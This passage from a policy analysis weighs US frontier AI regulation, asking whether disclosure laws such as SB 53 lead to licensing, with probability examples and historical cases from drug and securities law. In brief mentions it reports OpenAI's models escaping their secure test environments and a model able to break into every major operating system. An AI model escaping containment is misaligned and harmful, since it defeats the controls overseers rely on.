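| They act in time | The act contains no emergency power | Officials can order an immediate halt, then must go to court to extend it |

ARI would begin with government examiners because it sees no healthy market for private verification yet. Its model is the Federal Reserve's continuous supervision of the largest banks. The examiners would check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Once there were enough accredited verifiers for a type of risk, they could take over much of the work of checking that developers follow their frameworks. The developer would then choose one verifier and the government would assign another. The government alone would continue to decide whether a framework was good enough.

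The plan for automated AI R&D comes closest to addressing the problem that METR found. Developers would file confidential reports every three months, and within four business days of discovering a major change. ARI borrowed this arrangement from the financial reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings would have to include measures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of AI output that humans review. Under this plan, officials could probably have examined evidence like Anthropic's without revealing it to competitors, and Anthropic's main reason for the redactions would have been much weaker. The public would still see only summaries of the material on safety and oversight, and periodic reports that combined the companies' data.

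In an emergency, designated senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, by comparison, a provisional order could last 45 days without court approval.

The plan consists mostly of binding standards and audits, and a developer would not ordinarily need permission to release a model. But one provision could come close to licensing. If the developer and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the plan would halt further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. A 30-day dispute before release would delay as much revenue as the approval process in the earlier example. ARI has also written that models "must pass" an evaluation before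 they reach the public. That requirement is hard to distinguish from a licence if an official decides what counts as a pass.

The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Compliance would not protect developers from lawsuits, and states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

### A first step or a substitute

Safety advocates can agree that disclosure is inadequate and still disagree about whether to support a disclosure law. The Institute for Law & AI treats SB 53 as a law to repair, and Bullock, who works there, lists reporting requirements among the first steps towards competent regulation. If lawmakers lack good evidence, an imperfect law that provides some is better than no law.

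ARI is more worried that disclosure will replace stronger rules. It supports California's SB 53 as a first step, and that law leaves other states free to do more. A federal copy that overrode state law could, for example, end Illinois's annual audits before the first one takes place in 2028. ARI therefore says that a federal law without binding standards and independent verification must not override any state law on frontier AI. Even under ARI's own blueprint, compliance with a federal rule would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well.

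Some safety advocates fear that disclosure laws will displace stronger rules, while others expect them to lead to stronger rules, and the states offer evidence for both views. New York legislators passed a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, but a few months later, even without federal intervention, the state adopted something much closer to California's disclosure law. Illinois started from a similar disclosure law and added audits.

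### The free-market replies

METR is a private organisation, and no statute required Anthropic to give it access. METR identified the misleading claim within three months of the August report, which supports the free-market view that verification doesn't have to come from government. Ball's 2025 proposal would give private bodies a much larger role in verification, and Thierer and Chilson also favour voluntary testing. Existing law helped too. The same week METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

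But private verification on these terms depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic could refuse METR's requests and decide what evidence the public saw, and a company with more to hide could refuse any outside review. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Customers, insurers or investors could demand better terms, but they may not care much about harm to strangers. Securities filings also reveal little about a company that never sells shares to the public.

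Stricter rules can fail as well. The EU has a binding duty to report serious incidents, yet its AI Office didn't receive a report from OpenAI about RubyGems. Federal examiners would also struggle to measure the risks. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and its main benchmark analysis gave an acceleration of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Officials required to intervene at 2 could have justified either intervening or holding back. ARI's rule against lowering safety margins might also make an early mistake harder to correct. These are good reasons to doubt that government would measure the danger precisely, but they don't show that the public is safer when only the developer sees the evidence.

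Free-market analysts can also argue that the failure of disclosure doesn't by itself justify licensing. In the earlier example, one model in 1,000 had a flaw that would cause a $200 billion disaster, so the expected harm was $200 million per model. A 30-day review would catch half of those flaws and cost $300 million. With the probabilities assumed at the start of this section, disclosure alone would prevent about $22 million of the expected harm, and disclosure with a power to intervene would prevent $65 million. Adding a licence would prevent half of the remaining harm, about $68 million, but the review would still cost $300 million. Lawmakers would do better to give someone the power to act on reports than to require approval for every model.

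The answer changes if dangerous flaws are more common. With disclosure and a power to intervene already in place, the benefits of licensing would exceed its costs once about 4.4 models in 1,000 had the flaw, compared with 3 in 1,000 without those rules. Lighter rules therefore weaken the case for licensing but don't defeat it, especially for models that can't be recalled after release. The argument is stronger against Third Way, which wants mandatory vetting before launch, than against ARI, which would mostly rely on standards, examinations and emergency orders.

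## Whether disclosure leads to licensing

The main reason for a free-market analyst to oppose a disclosure law is fear of a ratchet, in which one rule makes stricter rules more likely and a return to looser ones less likely. Publishing a safety framework costs a large developer very little, so the analyst could otherwise reasonably accept disclosure and reserve their opposition for licensing. An analyst who fears a ratchet also counts part of the cost of the licensing law that might follow against the disclosure law.

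ARI fears nearly the opposite, that disclosure will satisfy lawmakers and keep them from passing stronger rules. The two predictions differ on whether disclosure makes stronger rules more or less likely, so they can't both be right about the same law.

### Who has stated the fear

As California's legislature prepared to vote on SB 53, a disclosure bill, the journalist Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies opposed it as the "first step down an onerous slippery slope". Anthropic, however, endorsed the bill that week.

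Opponents of regulation have expressed this fear most directly when writing about government review of models rather than disclosure. In the Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026), AI executive Aaron Poynton wrote that once government offers a voluntary review, lawyers ask whether skipping it is risky, investors treat taking part as a sign of responsibility, and agencies consider buying only reviewed models. Eventually "the optional path becomes the expected one". Londoño warned in the same newspaper that if the Trump administration abandoned its light-touch approach, it would probably enact "even harsher regulations" when more powerful models arrived.

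Much free-market criticism of disclosure doesn't depend on the claim that disclosure leads to licensing, and would still apply if the Constitution forbade AI licensing. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* lists transparency mandates alongside licensing and wider liability in a general warning about new AI rules. Perault objects to compelled speech, and Rinehart objects to combining several instruments in one bill.

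Some free-market groups don't seem worried that disclosure will lead to licensing. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* calls SB 53 a "better first step" than SB 1047. Supporters of regulation also call the law a first step, but they want to go further. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that supporters saw it as a "critical first step", and a forum post, *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, calls starting small "a classic political strategy". Such remarks give opponents of licensing some reason for concern. But the next step supporters have in mind is often an audit rather than a license, and they may not be able to pass a stricter law.

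### How one rule could produce another

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known version of the ratchet argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the US federal government grew during wars and depressions and shrank afterwards, but not to its earlier size. Some emergency agencies and powers survived, and the public came to see them as normal.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), law professor Eugene Volokh examines how one decision can make a later one more likely even when many supporters of the first oppose the second. One of his examples is gun registration, which takes nobody's gun away but would make confiscation easier because officials would know where the guns are.

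Their work suggests several ways in which AI disclosure could lead to licensing. One is that staff at the office that receives the reports gain expertise, discover the limits of their powers, and may ask for more. The June 2026 House draft would have given $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Third Way puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million. With nearly seven times that budget, CAISI would have a stronger claim to act on its own test results.

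The reports can also create demand for action. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal to control AI much as government controls nuclear materials, cites "one disclosure after another of models behaving dangerously". Such disclosures can come from whistleblowers, companies' own announcements or legal duties. The FRONTIER Act would add many more disclosures. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, and a model's escape from its test environment would be reportable.

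A first law also makes the next one easier to write, because it already defines who counts as a large developer, where companies file their reports and who enforces the rules. Illinois used SB 53's definition of a large developer and added audits. The June House draft closely followed the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A legislator who wanted an approval power could add it to an existing statute.

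Finally, companies may come to favour rules that they already meet, and they have less reason to oppose stricter ones. Lyons quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who quipped that utilities often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition". Khan similarly argues that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's federal blueprint would act as a "tollbooth" for any start-up that reached the frontier.

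American drug law is probably the best historical example of such a ratchet. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels and made manufacturers declare dangerous ingredients such as opium, but it didn't require them to get permission to sell a medicine. The agency that enforced the act later campaigned for more power, and in 1933 it exhibited harmful products that the law couldn't stop. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by making manufacturers submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, though they could go ahead if the agency didn't object in time. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress required the agency to approve each new drug before it could be sold.

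Securities law moved the other way, from approval to disclosure. Kansas began to require official approval of share offerings in 1911, and many states copied it. The federal Securities Act of 1933 relied on disclosure, so the regulator can insist on a complete prospectus but can't reject an offering as a bad investment. In 1996 Congress stopped states from judging the merits of offerings of securities listed on the main national exchanges. Disclosure can therefore replace approval as well as lead to it. Even for medicines, where disclosure did lead to approval, the change took 56 years and followed two disasters.

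### A test in probabilities

The ratchet argument holds only if a disclosure law makes licensing more likely than it would have been otherwise. A licensing law passed after a disclosure law doesn't prove this, because it might have passed anyway.

Suppose a free-market analyst rates the harm from a disclosure law at 1 and the harm from licensing at 100. Without a disclosure law, the chance of licensing is 20 percent, so the expected harm is 20. If disclosure raises that chance to 30 percent, the expected harm is 31 (1 from the disclosure law and 30 from the risk of licensing), and the analyst should oppose disclosure unless the benefits of the reports exceed 11. If disclosure instead lowers the chance to 15 percent, perhaps because lawmakers feel they have dealt with the problem, the expected harm falls to 16, and the analyst should support disclosure even if the reports have no benefit.

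Small changes in the probability of licensing matter more than the cost of compliance. A rise of three percentage points adds 3 to the analyst's expected cost, three times the cost of disclosure. A fall of one point offsets the full cost of disclosure. Arguments about how many hours a safety framework takes to write are therefore mostly irrelevant to anyone who takes seriously the risk that disclosure leads to licensing.

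The example counts only the harms of licensing. Someone who thinks licensing would prevent a catastrophe could accept all its probabilities and still see the rise to 30 percent as a reason to favour disclosure.

### From a bar on releases to a disclosure law

New York's RAISE Act moved in the opposite direction from what the ratchet predicts. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush* (Salib 2025) describes the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, which covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training. It would have required them to publish a safety protocol and use "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion of damage. The state Attorney General could have sued violators for $10 million to $30 million. The bill barred developers from releasing models with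 an unreasonable risk, but it did not require them to seek an official's approval.

Salib, a law professor generally sceptical of AI regulation, supported the bill because it let companies choose their own safeguards. He answered four objections from the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who thought the penalties were badly scaled, the Attorney General lacked resources, key terms were vague and there might be too few auditors. None of the four objections was that publication would lead to licensing.

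The governor's amendment kept the duties to publish a framework and report incidents but removed the bar on releases. The Department of Financial Services can write further rules and could seek more power later, but so far New York has moved away from a binding safety standard.

California provides better evidence that disclosure rules lead to stricter ones. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Newsom signed two more AI bills a year after signing SB 53. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors. But neither bill includes the "kill switch" for models that SB 1047 would have required. In both California and Illinois, disclosure came before outside verification or at the same time, and no state has gone on to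 require approval before a model's release.

### What the companies asked for

In July 2025, before SB 53 passed, Anthropic published a plan for a disclosure law, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. It would have required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a system card with each new model. An attorney general could have sought fines for material violations, but developers would have had 30 days to correct a violation. The plan gave the government no power to approve or block a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk covered weapons of mass destruction and models that acted against their developers' and users' intentions, but not a person hacking a hospital with a model that followed instructions.

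On June 10, 2026, Anthropic proposed a much stricter plan, under which government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. For that reason, Khan compares the plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped build its successor, though he still opposed a general pause.

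OpenAI had moved away from licensing by June 2026. It advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS recounts, before any state had a frontier disclosure law. Its June 2026 blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them.

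| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | What government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Obtain a licence for a powerful model | Any unlicensed model |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Publish a framework and a system card | Nothing |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Wait for a federal evaluation, up to a deadline | Nothing |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Pass safety tests | A release that failed |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Assess risks and admit outside evaluators | Risky training |

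Anthropic's record fits the fear that companies come to favour stricter rules. It supported disclosure when it already published most of what the law would require, and later supported testing when it already ran many tests. Critics suspect it of wanting to burden its rivals, and David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". But OpenAI was subject to the same disclosure law and asked for less government control than it had requested in 2023. If disclosure laws reliably made companies want licensing, OpenAI should have moved in the same direction as Anthropic.

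An opponent of licensing still has reason to worry about OpenAI's blueprint, which calls the three state laws a foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint", and would let CAISI take on new responsibilities. Congress could turn the evaluation into a licence by deleting the deadline and letting CAISI block a release. That would be a smaller change than creating a pre-release evaluation from scratch, so a mandatory evaluation is probably a more dangerous first step for that opponent than a published report.

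### Congress and the White House

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, changed her position faster than either company. In February 2026 she and Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill under which experts would develop voluntary standards, according to the Office of Senator Young (2026). In October she published a framework with binding standards. Developers should not release covered models until an independent audit confirms that they meet federal standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). This would in effect be licensing, because developers would need an auditor's approval before release.

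Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework also includes disclosure and incident reports, but these didn't come first. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) traces the change from her voluntary bill to the framework and notes that safety concerns in the industry had grown radically in recent months. The framework is not yet a bill. A committee aide said it could become more than one bill, and that the penalties would depend on negotiations.

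Londoño replied for Cato two days later in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (2026). He argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a "unifying, preemptive statute" that replaced the patchwork of state laws. In November, he wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026) that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed rules but would have to get them past a president who favoured a light touch. He saw this as a chance for light regulation that dealt with the core concerns. This is close to the case in which disclosure makes licensing less likely, because a modest law now could reduce demand for a harsher one.

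The White House called Utah's HB 286 "unfixable" and said it conflicted with the president's AI agenda. The disclosure bill, from Republican legislators, would have required large developers to plan for safety, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, without creating an agency or letting private citizens sue. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the bill in *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation in Utah?* (Washington Examiner, 2026), arguing that if American states held back, European and Chinese rules would still shape what global companies did.

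The administration's stated objection was to a state setting AI policy, not to the risk that disclosure would lead to licensing. Utah is not among the three states with frontier AI laws. Three months after that dispute, the same administration briefly required an export licence for foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, under powers unrelated to a disclosure statute. Stopping a disclosure bill did not prevent licensing, so the chance of licensing without disclosure is clearly not zero.

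### Alarming models as the common cause

As AI models gain more dangerous capabilities, demand grows for both disclosure and licensing. Licensing could therefore follow disclosure, as expected under a regulatory ratchet, even if disclosure had no effect.

Suppose AI turns out to be alarming in half of all possible futures. In an alarming future, lawmakers pass a disclosure law 80 percent of the time and a licensing law 40 percent of the time. In a calm future, the figures are 20 percent and 5 percent. Suppose also that, within each kind of future, passing one law doesn't change the chance of passing the other. Lawmakers would still pass a licensing law in 33 percent of the futures with a disclosure law and 12 percent of those without one. An observer might wrongly conclude that disclosure had almost tripled the chance of licensing.

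The timing of the 2026 proposals fits this explanation well. Anthropic's 2025 plan left out ordinary hacking. By the time the company proposed a power to block releases, it had built a model that could break into every major operating system. Cantwell's framework mentions agents that escape secure testing environments, and it came a few months after OpenAI's models had escaped theirs. Third Way bases its case for mandatory vetting on what models can do, and points to the vetting of cars, medicines and nuclear technology.

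The reports that disclosure laws require can't have had much effect yet, because California has not published its first summary of incidents and New York's law is not in force. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos and OpenAI's announcement about its models' escape both increased demand for regulation, which is how a ratchet from disclosure to licensing could work. But disclosure laws seem to have contributed little to either announcement.

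None of this refutes Higgs, whose theory treats crises as the main cause of government growth. Disclosure might matter mainly when a crisis arrives, because an office that already has staff, definitions and a file of worrying reports can expand faster than a new one can be set up. The evidence so far makes it hard to believe that the state laws have produced a rise from 20 to 30 percent, but the record is too short to detect a rise of two or three points. It would help to check in a few years whether proposals for approval powers rely on mandatory reports, and whether states with disclosure laws go further than equally worried states without them.

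### Keeping the choices open

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the most developed case that gathering information leaves government with more choices. They oppose strict rules now, including an FDA-style licence, and want government to prepare instead. They argue that officials who start collecting sensitive information only when a crisis arrives will handle it badly, harming the companies as well as the public.

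Winter and Bullock answer the ratchet objection under the heading "Giving the Government a Hammer". They accept that officials with more capacity might act too soon, but they reply that elected politicians should oversee those officials, and that reporting rules and whistleblower protections do not lend themselves to abuse. They deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, partly because of how the government treated Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

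Winter and Bullock's reply deals better with abuse than with escalation. A reporting rule can make licensing more likely even if officials don't abuse it, because they can forward an alarming report to a legislature that then passes a licensing law in the ordinary way. Winter and Bullock also describe audits as the next step in their own plan, after transparency and reporting. They acknowledge that regulatory systems are hard to change once established, which is a reason to be careful with the first step as well as the last.

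An abandoned federal proposal helps their case. The Biden administration proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A reporting duty that rests on an executive order is evidently easy to undo, though one set by statute would be harder to remove.

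They also have a stronger argument, which the simple probability test leaves out. Disclosure could make licensing more likely but less harmful, because a well-informed government would write a narrower law. In the earlier example, suppose disclosure raises the chance of licensing from 20 to 30 percent but reduces its cost from 100 to 60. The expected cost is then 19, slightly below the 20 without disclosure. An opponent of licensing could therefore support disclosure even while believing in the ratchet. But nobody knows whether better information would improve the law that much, and lawmakers might ignore it in a panic.

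Winter and Bullock assume that a transformative technology with military uses will eventually need some government oversight. People who share this assumption will think licensing or something like it is fairly likely anyway and consider preparation very valuable, while people who expect AI to remain an ordinary commercial technology will see the same preparation mostly as a risk.

### Safeguards against escalation

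An expiry date, such as the three-year limit in the June House draft, means a law's supporters must win a second vote to keep it in force. This should make a ratchet from disclosure to licensing less likely, since blocking a bill is usually easier than repealing a law.

But a renewal bill gives legislators a convenient place to add new powers. Suppose a permanent disclosure law has a 5 percent chance of later gaining an approval power. A temporary one has a 40 percent chance of lapsing and a 10 percent chance of gaining that power on renewal. In the units used earlier, the possible lapse lowers the analyst's expected loss by at most 0.4, while the extra risk of licensing raises it by 5. Expiry is a good safeguard only if it lowers the chance of escalation. After September 11, 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them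 permanent.

Federal preemption, which overrides state law, can stop one state after another from adding requirements. But it shifts the risk of new requirements to Congress, where supporters of stronger rules will want something in return. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing such a bargain in September 2026. Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also create a duty of care and let government block the release of certain models, subject to challenge in federal court. State disclosure laws may therefore lead indirectly to federal licensing, because companies facing a patchwork of state laws ask Congress to override them, and Congress demands a power to block models in return.

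Preemption can also lock in looser rules. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would be unlikely to reverse a broad ban on state regulation or fill the gap soon. They propose that Congress choose a federal rule first and override only the state laws that conflict with it. The difficulty of passing federal laws also protects developers from licensing, because Congress would have to vote again to turn a disclosure statute into a licensing statute, unless the original gave an agency wide power to write rules.

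Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, shows how a voluntary rule can become binding without a new statute. NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014. Officials reorganized the annual audits of federal agencies to match it in 2016, and an executive order required the agencies to use it in 2017. The framework then spread to companies through government contracts, and states such as Ohio and Utah gave firms that followed it a defence against some lawsuits. President Obama's voluntary privacy principles of 2012 never became binding, because the government lacked similar leverage over the companies they covered and a 2015 draft bill found no sponsor. The cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for most private companies, so even the successful case stopped well short of licensing. Opponents of escalation should still watch procurement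 rules as closely as bills in Congress.

The most direct safeguard is a statute forbidding officials to use any existing law to require approval before an AI model's release. The June 2026 order's disclaimer of licensing was too narrow to prevent the export controls, and this broader ban would have given Anthropic a much better legal argument in June. It would also stop officials from acting in a real emergency unless Congress wrote an exception, and the exception could become the new route to licensing. A later Congress could also repeal the ban, most easily after a disaster, when the pressure for licensing would be strongest.
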